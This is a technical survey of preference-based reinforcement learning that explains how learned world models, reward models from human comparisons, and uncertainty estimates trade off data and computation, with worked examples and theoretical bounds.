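# Learning a world model alongside preference feedback in reinforcement learning: benefits and costs

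## How a policy is learned from comparisons, and where a world model enters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. Usually, every action earns a number, called the reward, and the program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human comparisons instead of a programmed reward. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, and the program learns a good way of acting from a collection of these answers. The approach suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily score with a formula, such as doing a backflip.

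These answers carry information about what is good but very little about what happens after a certain action, which is information the program also needs. It can learn this piecemeal, by acting a great deal and keeping track of what turned out well, or it can learn a separate predictor of the next state, called a world model, dynamics model or transition model. A world model can greatly reduce how much the program has to act. But it takes data and computation to build, it will be wrong somewhere, and its errors will affect any policy that relies on it.

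### States, actions and policy iteration

At each moment the environment is in some state *s*, such as the angles and speeds of a walking robot's joints. The program chooses an action *a*, and the environment moves to a next state *s′* with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to each state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the policy starts there.

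A rollout is a run of a policy for a number of steps, and an imagined rollout is one run inside a world model. An environment step is one action taken in the real environment, or in the simulator that replaces it in an experiment.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, give a classic recipe for finding the best policy when *R* and *T* are both available. It goes by the name of policy iteration and repeats two steps. Evaluation works out how good the current policy is, by solving one equation per state:

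$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_\pi(s')$$

Improvement then goes through the states and asks whether a different first action would do better:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_\pi(s') \Big)$$

Each round strictly improves the policy until no change helps, at which point it is optimal. This guarantee assumes that every value on the right-hand side is exact. Modern systems replace the exact tables with neural networks and lose the guarantee, but most still alternate between estimating how good the policy is and improving it.

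Both formulas contain *R* and *T*, which are unknown at the start in preference-based learning. Comparisons provide an estimate of *R*, but methods differ in how they handle *T*. Model-free methods do not estimate it. After each real step, they adjust their value estimates towards what happened, and averaging over many steps replaces the sum over *s′*. Model-based methods estimate *T* from observed steps and use the estimate to plan, to produce behaviour or to train the policy.

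The survey's account of the trade-off between computation and data still holds up well. Model-free methods need little computation for each step of experience, but they often need a great deal of data because they use it inefficiently. At the other extreme, a program can refit its model and recompute the best policy from scratch after every step. This makes the most use of the data but, according to Kaelbling and colleagues, is extremely demanding computationally even for fairly small problems. Dyna, an architecture from around 1990, falls between the two. After each real step it updates the model and the policy, then makes a fixed number of extra policy updates at randomly chosen states and actions, using the model's predictions in place of new experience. Much of today's model-based work recognisably descends from Dyna.

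### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard way to get from answers to an estimate of *R* is to train a reward model, a function that gives every state and action a number. Summed over a segment of behaviour, these numbers make a total. Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the totals of two segments. The Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the totals into the probability that a person prefers segment 1:

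$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Totals of 3 and 2 give a 73% chance of preferring the first, and so do totals of 103 and 102, because the chance depends only on the difference between the totals.

Training then adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the answers people gave. With *y* = 1 when the person chose segment 1 and *y* = 0 otherwise, the loss over all comparisons is

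$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y)\log P(2 \succ 1) \,\big]$$

For the totals of 3 and 2, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if the person chose the second. The more surprising choice gives a larger loss and changes the reward model more. This is ordinary two-way classification, except that the classifier is only a means of learning a reward function.

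*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that plans with learned models, notes that a comparison shows which segment has the higher utility but not the scale, so many reward functions fit the same answers equally well. This is often harmless, but it can matter when actions have uncertain outcomes, since choosing between two gambles depends on how much better one prize is than another. It can also matter when an algorithm adds another quantity to the learned reward. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, inconsistency in people's answers helps to determine the scale. A 60–40 split implies a gap of about 0.4 between the segments' total rewards, whereas perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order.

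The transition probabilities *T* appear nowhere in this loss. A comparison trains the reward model and leaves the world model as it was.

### Early versions, with and without a simulator

Preference-based policy iteration, published in full in 2012, predates the use of deep networks for this problem. It kept the loop of evaluation and improvement but replaced numerical values with comparisons between actions. In each sampled state, the program tried two actions several times each, following its current policy after the first step. If one action's rollouts were clearly better, the program recorded a preference for that action. It then trained a ranker on all the recorded preferences to order the available actions in any state. The next policy chose the top-ranked actions, and the cycle repeated. A practical advantage was that the program could learn from a pair of mediocre actions even where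 no single best action stood out.

The procedure has to return repeatedly to exactly the same state and try a different action each time. A physical robot cannot do that, so the method requires a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, studied a problem with no usable simulator. Their motivating case was a swarm of robots, for which they considered simulators too slow and too inaccurate. So they had the expert rank whole demonstrations. The robot shows a policy, the expert judges whether it beats the best one so far, and the program updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks the next policy to show. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two standard test problems, steering an underpowered car out of a valley and dosing a simulated cancer patient. Akrour and colleagues contrast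 this with the method that ranks actions state by state. Ranking whole policies removes the need for a simulator, but the feedback is much coarser, since one answer covers everything the policy did. Another option is to learn a world model, which is a simulator the program builds for itself and which brings its own inaccuracies.

### The model-free loop: PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the algorithm most often used as a comparison in later model-based work, is model-free. Its loop has the following steps.

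1. Before any person gets involved, the policy explores. Its only reward is for novelty: it earns more in states that lie far from those already in its memory. The aim is to have varied behaviour to show, because a person learns nothing from comparing two clips of random twitching.
2. The program picks pairs of segments and a teacher compares them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, with the Bradley-Terry loss.
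4. The program goes back through its entire memory of past steps and replaces every stored reward with the new reward model's estimate.
5. The policy trains on this relabelled memory, using a standard model-free algorithm called soft actor-critic, while it continues to collect new steps. Then the loop returns to the teacher.

Algorithms that reuse old experience need fewer environment steps, but here the old experience carries rewards from earlier, worse versions of the reward model, and training on a mixture of old and new rewards is unstable. A 2017 method avoided this problem by learning only from fresh experience, which takes more environment steps. Lee and colleagues instead relabelled the old experience with rewards from the current reward model, so they could keep using it.

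On three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues' reimplementation of the 2017 method performed worse than its counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. A synthetic labeller made these comparisons by looking up the hidden true reward and always preferring the segment with more of it. Most papers use such labellers because they are fast and make the results measurable, but they are more consistent than people. Lee and colleagues also made comparisons themselves, using 50 to teach a simulated one-legged hopper to do a backflip. With 200, they got a simulated walker to use both legs, whereas the benchmark's hand-written reward had produced a policy that got top scores while walking on one.

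PEBBLE is a hard baseline to beat because it already reuses its data heavily and uses some environment steps before the first comparison. It never predicts a next state, so all the behaviour it learns from, and every clip it shows, comes from actions it took in the environment.

### Four places for a world model

A world model can enter this loop at several points. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) uses one to plan, to generate behaviour to compare and to pre-train the reward model. Other researchers have built knowledge of the dynamics into the reward model itself.

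The most direct use of a world model is to plan with it or train the policy on it. A planner proposes many sequences of actions, runs each forward in the world model, and adds up the rewards that the reward model assigns. It executes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again at the next step. Alternatively, the policy trains on imagined rollouts as if they were real experience, much as in Dyna. UBP2 does both. It starts with no data and learns its world model, reward model and value function together from the steps it takes. A planner chooses the actions while comparisons are coming in. Once the budget of comparisons has run out, a learned policy takes over, because planning at every step is slow.

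A world model can also generate the behaviour that people compare. The program simulates two rollouts and shows them to a person without executing either. When a robot works next to a human arm, this lets the person reject a dangerous motion before it happens. But the simulated behaviour may be impossible in reality, and the person's answer still trains the reward model on states that the real policy may never reach.

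Pre-training the reward model requires a few demonstrations, which may be poor. The program imitates them, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the imitation, and runs the results inside the world model. It then ranks the results on the assumption that less noise means better behaviour. This produces comparisons before anyone has answered a question, but their accuracy depends on that assumption.

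The remaining use of a world model is to shape the features of the reward model. The network that estimates reward also learns to predict what an action leads to, so that states and actions with similar consequences get similar features. An answer about one segment then carries over to others that look different but lead to the same place. The policy can then train in the real environment exactly as in PEBBLE. Strictly speaking, such a method is still model-free, since no world model is used to plan, generate behaviour or train the policy. Prediction errors also do less harm here than in the other three uses. A wrong prediction makes the reward model a little worse, whereas the same error in a planner can direct the policy towards a state that does not exist.

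### What to count

A claim that one method is more efficient than another can refer to several quantities, and a method may use less of one but more of another.

Comparisons take a person's time. Environment steps wear out the machine, carry risk and take hours of running time, or simulator time in an experiment. A fair count of steps includes those used to train the world model and any exploration before the first comparison, but reported figures sometimes omit these or list them separately. Liu and colleagues make a decent argument for listing them separately, because what happens when a robot arm moves is the same for every user, so one world model can serve many people with different preferences. In a made-up example, training the world model takes 10,000 steps and each new user then takes 1,000, while a model-free method takes 3,000 per user. The two methods break even at five users.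 A single user would take 11,000 steps with the world model and 3,000 without it, while fifty users would take 60,000 with it and 150,000 without it.

Abstracts tend to omit how much computation planning with a world model takes. A planner that tries 500 sequences of 10 actions makes 5,000 predictions before it takes one real step, or 25,000 if it uses five world models instead of one.

The last drawback is bias, which is error that remains however many answers the system collects. Noise in people's answers averages out, but a world model with the wrong friction, or one trained without examples of the robot falling over, will keep causing errors in the policy until someone changes its data or improves its design. Bias is harder to quantify than the other drawbacks because it has no natural unit. The closest measure is the gap between a policy's return in the world model and its return in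 the real environment.

### Ensembles, optimism and pessimism

A system that knew where its world model was unreliable could take that into account. The usual way to estimate this is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are sparse, because each extrapolates differently. PEBBLE applied this to the reward model. One of its methods for choosing which pairs of segments to show the person was to pick those on which three reward models disagreed most. This worked better than choosing pairs at random on a four-legged walking task but made no difference on two simpler tasks.

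Disagreement between models is an imperfect measure of how much they could still learn from more data, because it also reflects randomness in the environment, which no amount of data removes. Nabail and colleagues accept this mixture for their world model but use a measure that separates the two for their reward model. A worse problem is that models can share the same error, in which case their disagreement is low even though they are all wrong.

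Given a measure of uncertainty, a planner can add it to an action's score or subtract it. Adding it, called optimism, makes the program favour actions with uncertain outcomes and learn from the results, whether good or bad. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an environment in which random exploration needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the goal even once, while the rule "assume any untried action leads directly to goal" needs on the order of *n*². For *n* = 20, that is about a million steps against 400. UBP2 is a current example. Its planner scores an imagined rollout by its expected reward plus weighted bonuses for uncertainty in the reward model, the world model and the value function.

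Subtracting the uncertainty is called pessimism, and it is used mainly when the program has a fixed set of logged data and cannot collect more. In that setting, an optimistic program would act on its most speculative guesses without being able to test them. Pessimism guards against model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in the world model by using its errors but performs badly in reality. But *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) objects that keeping the policy close to familiar data limits generalisation, which is a large part of the reason for having a world model.

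### One improvement step, worked through

In an example state with two actions, the world model predicts that action A reaches a state worth 1 with probability 0.8, and action B reaches a state worth 1.4 with probability 0.5. All other outcomes are worth 0. The improvement step computes expected values of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 for B, so it picks A.

Now suppose that A's true probability is 0.6. Then A is worth 0.6 and B is still worth 0.7, so the step has made the policy worse. Luck alone can produce an error this large. If the program has tried A ten times, there is about a one in six chance that A succeeded eight or more times.

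More comparisons cannot correct this error if they train only the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a person comparing the two good outcomes will prefer B's about 60% of the time. After thousands of answers, the reward model will have the gap of 0.4 almost exactly right, but the estimate of 0.8 will be unchanged. Trying A another hundred times would change that estimate. The observed frequency would then typically lie within about 0.05 of 0.6, and B would usually rank above A. If the comparisons involve new real behaviour, the transitions from those environment steps can correct the world model, but the person's answers still do not.

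However, an error in the world model does harm only if it changes a decision. A is the better choice whenever its probability exceeds 0.7. If the true probability had been 0.75 and the estimate 0.95, the error would have been just as large, but the choice would have been right. Average prediction error is therefore at best a rough guide to the harm a world model does.

A policy that takes A in the real environment and feeds the results back to the world model will eventually correct the mistake. A model-free learner misled by the same ten lucky tries would recover in the same way. The mistake is permanent with logged data or with a world model that stays frozen after pre-training.

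Uncertainty estimates can help in either case. Suppose the ensemble's spread gives an adjustment of 0.15 for A and 0.02 for B. A pessimistic planner subtracts the adjustment, compares 0.65 with 0.68, and correctly picks B. An optimistic planner adds it, compares 0.95 with 0.72, picks A, and collects the data that will correct its estimate. But if every member of the ensemble predicts about 0.8 for A, the spread is close to zero and both planners choose A with no warning that the estimate is wrong.

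Comparisons can train the world model directly if people judge which rollout is more physically realistic instead of which is better at the task. The probability that the world model assigns to a rollout then replaces total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider a maze in which the world model wrongly lets a robot pass through a wall. Someone judging task performance may well prefer this shortcut and so reinforce the error, whereas someone judging realism will reject it. In small simulated worlds with a synthetic labeller, however, they needed around a million realism comparisons to match training on 1,000 observed transitions.

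## What theory says about the comparisons and environment steps needed

The trade-off of a million comparisons against 1,000 observed transitions comes from a few small simulated worlds and would differ in others. A theorem covers every environment that meets its assumptions, though these can be strong. Most theorems on preference-based learning give only the rate at which the need for data grows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A reader can use them to work out how that need changes when a task gets twice as long, but not how many answers a particular person will have to give.

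### Regret bounds and sample-complexity bounds

Theorists usually divide experience into episodes of *H* steps from a starting state. Regret is the return lost while learning, which is the gap between the best policy's return and the return of the policy that ran, summed over all episodes. Preference-based methods usually run two policies per round to get a pair to compare, and both policies' gaps count toward regret.

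A regret bound is an upper limit on this total after *K* rounds. If the limit is 10√*K*, the average loss per round is at most 1 after 100 rounds and at most 0.1 after 10,000. If the limit is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than *K*, the average loss per round approaches zero as *K* increases.

A sample-complexity bound gives an amount of data after which the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose return is within ε of the best. It ignores losses during learning, so it suits a simulator, where a bad episode only wastes time. Regret suits a hospital better because it counts those losses. If regret over *K* rounds is at most *C*√*K*, the average gap falls to ε after about *C*²/ε² rounds, so with either kind of theorem, halving ε typically takes four times the data.

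### Separate prices for steps and comparisons

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, gave what they describe as the first bounds on environment steps and comparisons that hold after a finite amount of data. They count the two separately because comparisons are often more expensive. Their setting has *S* states, *A* actions, episodes of *H* steps and a best total reward between 0 and 1.

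The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state, it first learns to get there, using an artificial reward of 1 for arriving. From that state it tries two actions, follows each with the best policy found so far, and has the person compare the two results. A dueling bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options through noisy pairwise comparisons, picks the next two actions to try. The comparisons require neither a reward model nor a world model, and any reinforcement learning algorithm for small finite environments can be used to learn to reach each state.

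Xu and colleagues also analyse a version with a simulator that can start from any state. The leading terms of their results are as follows.

| Setting | Steps | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| With a simulator | *H*³*SA*/ε² | *H*²*SA*/ε² |
| Without one, each contest stops at a fixed accuracy | *H*³*S*²*A*/ε³ | *H*²*SA*/ε² |
| Without one, contests use all the exploration | *H*²*S*²*A*/ε² | *HS*²*A*/ε² |
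| Lower bound for any algorithm | *HSA*/ε² | *SA*/ε² |

Without a simulator, letting the contests use all the exploration divides the leading term of the step count by *H*/ε but multiplies the comparisons by *S*/*H*. With 100 states, 10 steps per episode and ε = 0.1, that would make the leading term 100 times smaller and require 10 times more comparisons. Both step counts also contain an exploration term of order *S*⁴*AH*³/ε, which is much larger than the leading terms in this example. The saving in steps therefore starts to appear in the guarantee only when ε falls below about 0.01, whereas the extra comparisons appear at every ε.

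The simulator row matters more for the value of a world model, since a simulator that gets every transition right is a perfect world model. Compared with stopping each contest at a fixed accuracy without a simulator, using one cuts the steps by at least a factor of *S*/ε but doesn't change the number of comparisons. Under the lower bound, even a better use of the simulator could reduce the comparisons by at most a factor of about *H*². So for this family of algorithms, perfect knowledge of the dynamics mainly saves steps.

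These bounds assume that if one policy has a higher value than another, its rollouts win more than half of the comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. This assumption can fail even when every comparison is answered accurately. Xu and colleagues compare a policy that earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise with one that always earns 0.01. The first policy earns ten times as much on average but loses 90% of the comparisons. They also prove that accurate answers can produce a cycle among three policies. For instance, suppose policy A earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, policy B 1, 6 or 8, and policy C 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine, so a learner that relies only on wins never settles on one policy.

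Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, object to a more basic assumption in much of this theory, that a hidden reward generates people's preferences. For example, someone might reject every plan that carries any chance of a fatal accident and rank the remaining plans by average benefit. No reward function can express this, because a higher average benefit would outweigh any finite penalty if the accident were rare enough. The paper shows that a best policy can exist even when no reward expresses the goal, but this result does not establish how many comparisons are needed to find one.

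### Learning the dynamics and the reward together

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what was, to their knowledge, the first regret guarantee for preference-based learning. Their model-based method keeps one probability distribution over possible transition tables and another over possible reward tables. Twice in each round, it draws one table of each kind and computes the optimal policy for that pair. Both policies then run in the real environment, and a person compares the rollouts. The observed transitions narrow the distribution over transition tables, and the person's answer narrows the distribution over reward tables. While these distributions are still wide, the sampled tables differ and so do the policies, so the method explores without an explicit bonus.

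Evidence about the dynamics arrives much faster than evidence about the reward. Two rollouts yield 2*H* transitions but only one answer, which depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. If both rollouts visit the same state-action pairs equally often, each is equally likely to be preferred, so the answer carries no information about the reward, though the transitions still improve the world model. Some standard proofs for numerical rewards assume that every run provides information about its own reward, so Novoseller and colleagues had to use a different technique.

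The proof for Dueling Posterior Sampling requires a finite environment, rewards that add up over steps, and a probability of preferring one rollout over another that rises linearly with the difference in their total rewards. With the paper's scaling, a gap of 0.2 means a 70% chance of preferring the better rollout. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes the long run and gives no useful bound for any particular number of rounds. Xu and colleagues criticise it on this point because the estimates it relies on could take a time exponential in *H* to converge. Drawing and solving tables is also slow enough to restrict the method to a few states. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a small grid and a random 20-state environment, their contest-based algorithm did better, although they had to adapt Dueling Posterior Sampling to a goal it was not designed for.

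*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to environments with very many states. Its algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning, uses least-squares regression to fit a transition model and a preference function, which gives the probability that one rollout is preferred to another. For each fit, it keeps a confidence set of all candidates that match the past data almost as well as the best one. With high probability, each set contains the true function. The largest disagreement between any two members of a set measures the remaining uncertainty, much as disagreement in an ensemble does, but this measure is supported by a proof.

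The algorithm then throws out every policy that some other policy would beat even with all the uncertainty counted in the loser's favour. Among the survivors, it runs the two whose rollouts are the most uncertain, and the person compares them. If the transition model has *d*<sub>P</sub> unknown parameters, the preference function has *d*<sub>T</sub>, and both are linear in them, the regret after *K* episodes is at most of order

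$$d_P\sqrt{HK} + d_T\sqrt{K}$$

The regret bound does not include the number of states. Regret here is measured in win probability instead of reward, so a policy that loses to the best one 70% of the time adds 0.2, the excess over 50%. For nonlinear models, the Eluder dimension replaces the parameter count. It is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs on which a model can fit all the earlier inputs and still be badly wrong about each new one. The theorem assumes that the true dynamics and the true preference function lie in the classes the algorithm searches, and that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. It does not require rewards that add up over steps.

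Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order *d*<sub>P</sub>√*K* + *d*<sub>T</sub>√*K* on some linear problem of this kind. This lower bound matches their upper bound except for a factor of √*H* on the transition term and logarithmic factors. Because it holds for every algorithm, the transition term applies even to model-free methods, which never estimate the transition probabilities.

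In an extension, the program runs *n* policies per episode and the person compares every pair. For the same total number of rollouts, the preference term shrinks by a factor of √*n* and the transition term stays the same. With *n* = 4, the person makes six comparisons per four rollouts, and the preference term halves. Once uncertainty about the dynamics dominates, more comparisons have almost no benefit.

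The algorithm is mostly of theoretical interest because it has to search over all policies, including those that depend on the whole history. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) list it as having no practical implementation, and they wrote an approximate one for their experiments.

The regret theorem for UBP2, the method that plans with bonuses for uncertainty, has a similar two-part form. Nabail and colleagues prove that after *N* episodes the regret is at most of order

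$$H^3\sqrt{N}\,\big(\Gamma_d^{3/2} + \Gamma_r^{3/2}\big) + e_N$$

Here *H* is the planning horizon. Γ<sub>d</sub> and Γ<sub>r</sub> are the maximum information gains, the most one could learn about the dynamics and the reward, respectively, from a given number of episodes. They grow slowly with *N* when the dynamics and reward functions are smooth. The last term, *e*<sub>N</sub>, is the accumulated error of the value function. For the bound to be sublinear, *e*<sub>N</sub> must grow more slowly than *N*, and the information gains must grow more slowly than roughly the cube root of *N*.

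*N* is the number of episodes, and the number of comparisons is not in the formula. The bound is therefore the same whether the person answered ten questions or ten thousand, provided that the reward model's error bars are right. In the theorem, both models are Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach error bars to their predictions, and Nabail and colleagues assume that these error bars are well calibrated. They also assume a perfect planner, although they treat imperfect planning separately. The working system uses ensembles of neural networks and an approximate planner. Nabail and colleagues concede that the ensembles may not match the theory and that the role of preference learning in the guarantee could be more explicit. The theorem therefore supports planning with uncertainty bonuses in general, but it is not evidence that UBP2 needs fewer answers from people.

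### Fixed data and imagined comparisons

The clearest account of how the two kinds of data interact comes from the setting without any further environment steps. Pace and colleagues start from *N*<sub>o</sub> logged transitions and can ask for *N*<sub>p</sub> comparisons. The logs train the world model and the comparisons train the reward model. The final policy is the one that does best in the worst case, over all dynamics and rewards that fit the data well. Pace and colleagues prove one theorem for comparing pairs of logged rollouts and another for Sim-OPRL, their method of comparing imagined rollouts. For logged rollouts, the gap between the best policy and the learned one is at most of order

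$$\underbrace{H R_{\max}\, C_T \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_o}}}_{\text{transition term}} + \underbrace{\kappa\, C_R \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_p}}}_{\text{reward term}}$$

leaving out logarithms and the complexity of the two model classes. *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible total reward. *C*<sub>T</sub> is a coverage factor, which measures how much larger the world model's error can be along the best policy's path than it is on average in the logs. If the best policy goes somewhere the logs never went, *C*<sub>T</sub> can be infinite, and then there is no guarantee at all. *C*<sub>R</sub> plays the same role for the reward model.

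With imagined rollouts, the transition term stays the same and *C*<sub>R</sub> disappears from the reward term. For example, suppose the logged behaviour took the right action half the time at each of ten steps, and that a wrong action loses reward without changing the next state. Each right action then appears in half of the logs used to train the world model. But only about one log in a thousand contains all ten, so a person comparing logged rollouts almost never sees the best behaviour. The world model can be used to generate a rollout with all ten right actions for the person to compare. How much this helps depends on how well the reward model could have judged that rollout from comparisons of logged rollouts that mix right and wrong actions, which *C*<sub>R</sub> measures.

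The factor κ in both theorems reflects how flat the Bradley-Terry curve becomes when one rollout is much better than the other. If total rewards differ by at most 1, κ is about 5, but if they can differ by 5, it is about 150. Since the number of comparisons grows with the square of κ, the larger range requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons for the same ε. Near-unanimous answers provide little information about the size of the reward gap, whether the rollouts are real or imagined.

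The theorem for imagined rollouts gives an explicit exchange rate between the world model and the person. Write ε for the target gap and ε<sub>T</sub> for the gap that would remain if the system had the true reward but still had to rely on its world model. The comparisons must then make up the difference, and the number needed grows as

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_T)^2}$$

If the target is a total error of 20 on a scale where returns run from 0 to 100, a world model with ε<sub>T</sub> = 5 allows an error of 15 from the reward model, while one with ε<sub>T</sub> = 15 allows only 5. The worse world model therefore needs nine times as many comparisons, and the number goes to infinity as ε<sub>T</sub> approaches 20. The transition term shrinks with the square root of the number of logged transitions, so reducing it from 15 to 5 takes about nine times as many. Pace and colleagues note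 that ε<sub>T</sub> is not formally a floor on the total error. An error in the reward model could happen to cancel one in the world model, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

Both theorems concern systems that learn a world model and train the final policy with it, and they differ only in where the compared rollouts come from. The disappearance of *C*<sub>R</sub> therefore supports using an existing world model to generate rollouts for comparison, but leaves open whether a model-free method would need fewer comparisons. The theorems also assume that people judge imagined rollouts by the same reward as real ones. The exact method can't be run in practice because nobody can compute the right widths for its confidence sets. The practical version uses ensembles and penalties with adjustable weights instead.

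### Guarantees without a world model

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for a model-free method. They start with a setting in which the program gets a single score at the end of each episode, and then extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons. Their algorithm searches for a value function and a reward function together, and picks the most optimistic pair that still fits the data. To collect comparisons, it follows the current policy for some number of steps and a fixed reference policy after that, and sets the result against the reference policy alone. The number of comparisons it needs is of order

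$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters in the function classes. *C*<sub>cov</sub>, the coverability, is a property of the environment. Imagine the best possible spread of data over states and actions. Coverability is the largest factor by which any policy could visit some state and action more often than that spread does. In a finite environment it is at most *SA*, since an even spread gives every state and action a share of 1/(*SA*).

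The method needs a rich enough set of value functions instead of a transition model. The set must contain the optimal value function, and one step of lookahead from any function in it must give a function that a second, helper set can represent. This second condition, Bellman completeness, is demanding because adding a function to the first set can break it. Chen, Jia and colleagues allow for approximation error, but only a little. If the sets miss the right functions by a small amount, the final gap grows by that amount times *C*<sub>cov</sub>*H*², which is 1,000 when coverability (*C*<sub>cov</sub>) is 10 and there are ten steps (*H*).

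They also show that fitting the reward model by itself and adding optimism only afterwards, to the value function, can fail, although this is a natural way to combine the standard Bradley-Terry fit with exploration. In the worst case, the wrong reward model keeps the program in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the reward model, however much experience it gathers. Their remedy, the joint search, requires a nested optimisation, maximising over some functions while minimising over others, which they describe as computationally inefficient. For end-of-episode scores in environments without randomness, they give a simpler algorithm that needs neither the nested optimisation nor Bellman completeness.

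Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, use random draws to produce optimistic estimates. In their proof, they keep only the draws that are optimistic and divide by the probability of such a draw. If half of the draws are optimistic, this increases the bound by at most a factor of two. Chen, Jia and colleagues group this work with earlier results that assume a well-behaved reward, which they aim to avoid assuming.

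### Putting the bounds side by side

These formulas are upper bounds, so they give an amount of data that is enough. A loose proof or a weaker assumption makes a bound larger without making the method any worse, so comparing the bounds does not show which method needs the least data.

Bounds with the same 1/ε² dependence can differ greatly in size, as a rough calculation shows. If an environment has 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and the designer knows nothing else about it, its transition table has *S*²*A* = 40,000 entries. With *d*<sub>P</sub> equal to that number, Preference-based Optimistic Planning needs about *d*<sub>P</sub>²*H*/ε² = 1.6 × 10¹⁰/ε² episodes, with one comparison in each. The model-free bound of Chen, Jia and colleagues, with both *C*<sub>cov</sub> and *d* equal to *SA* = 400, is 1.6 × 10⁸/ε² comparisons, a hundred times fewer.

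If the designer knows that the environment is a mixture of three known simulators in unknown proportions, *d*<sub>P</sub> falls from 40,000 to 3. The preference function still has 400 parameters, and the model-based bound drops to about 1.6 × 10⁵/ε². The model-free bound is now a thousand times larger, because it does not depend on what the designer knows about the dynamics. The environment may be the same in both cases, with only the designer's knowledge of its dynamics changed. The contest algorithm of Xu and colleagues needs about 4 × 10⁴/ε² comparisons in either case, fewer than both bounds, but it takes many more steps and only works in small finite environments. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and the ε for Preference-based Optimistic Planning is a probability of winning instead of an amount of reward.

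Lower bounds are better for comparing methods because they apply to every algorithm. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove one for episodes of only two steps, where the transition probabilities are already known and the reward follows a simple formula with *d* parameters. A program that sees the reward after each step can learn a good policy in about *d*²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the total, then in some cases every algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in *d*, even though the program starts with a perfect world model. The proof covers total scores and not comparisons, but Chen, Jia and colleagues regard comparisons as even weaker feedback, so it would be surprising if comparisons avoided the problem. The bound for Preference-based Optimistic Planning avoids it by assuming a preference function of low complexity.

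None of these theorems proves that a method with a learned world model needs fewer comparisons, or fewer steps, than every method without one. The only proved separation is between feedback after each step and feedback on the whole episode. The results make it plausible that a world model helps most where the dynamics are simple to describe, steps are hard to collect and the data cover the behaviour that matters. But all the guarantees for learned world models assume that the algorithm can represent the true dynamics, so none covers a world model whose design leaves a lasting bias.

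## Errors in the world model: what is proved and what tests show

Other theoretical results hold even when the algorithm cannot represent the true dynamics. They bound how wrong a world model's predicted returns can be, given its error at each step. These bounds apply whatever causes the error, so they cover lasting bias as well as a shortage of data.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, that only the world model is wrong, and that its one-step error is at most *e* for every state and action. The error is measured in total variation, which is the amount of probability the world model puts on the wrong next states. For example, if two outcomes have true chances of 60% and 40% and the world model predicts 61% and 39%, the error is 0.01.

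Now run the same policy from the same state in the real environment and in the world model. The first reward is the same in both. After one step, the two sets of state probabilities differ by at most *e*. Every further step carries the existing difference forward and adds at most *e* to it, so after *t* steps the difference is at most *te*. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at that point also differs by at most *te*. Over *H* steps, the predicted return is therefore off by at most

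$$0 + e + 2e + \dots + (H-1)e = e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

With *e* = 0.01, that is 1.9 out of a possible 20 at *H* = 20 and 49.5 out of a possible 100 at *H* = 100, so the allowed error grows 26 times larger when the number of steps grows five times larger.

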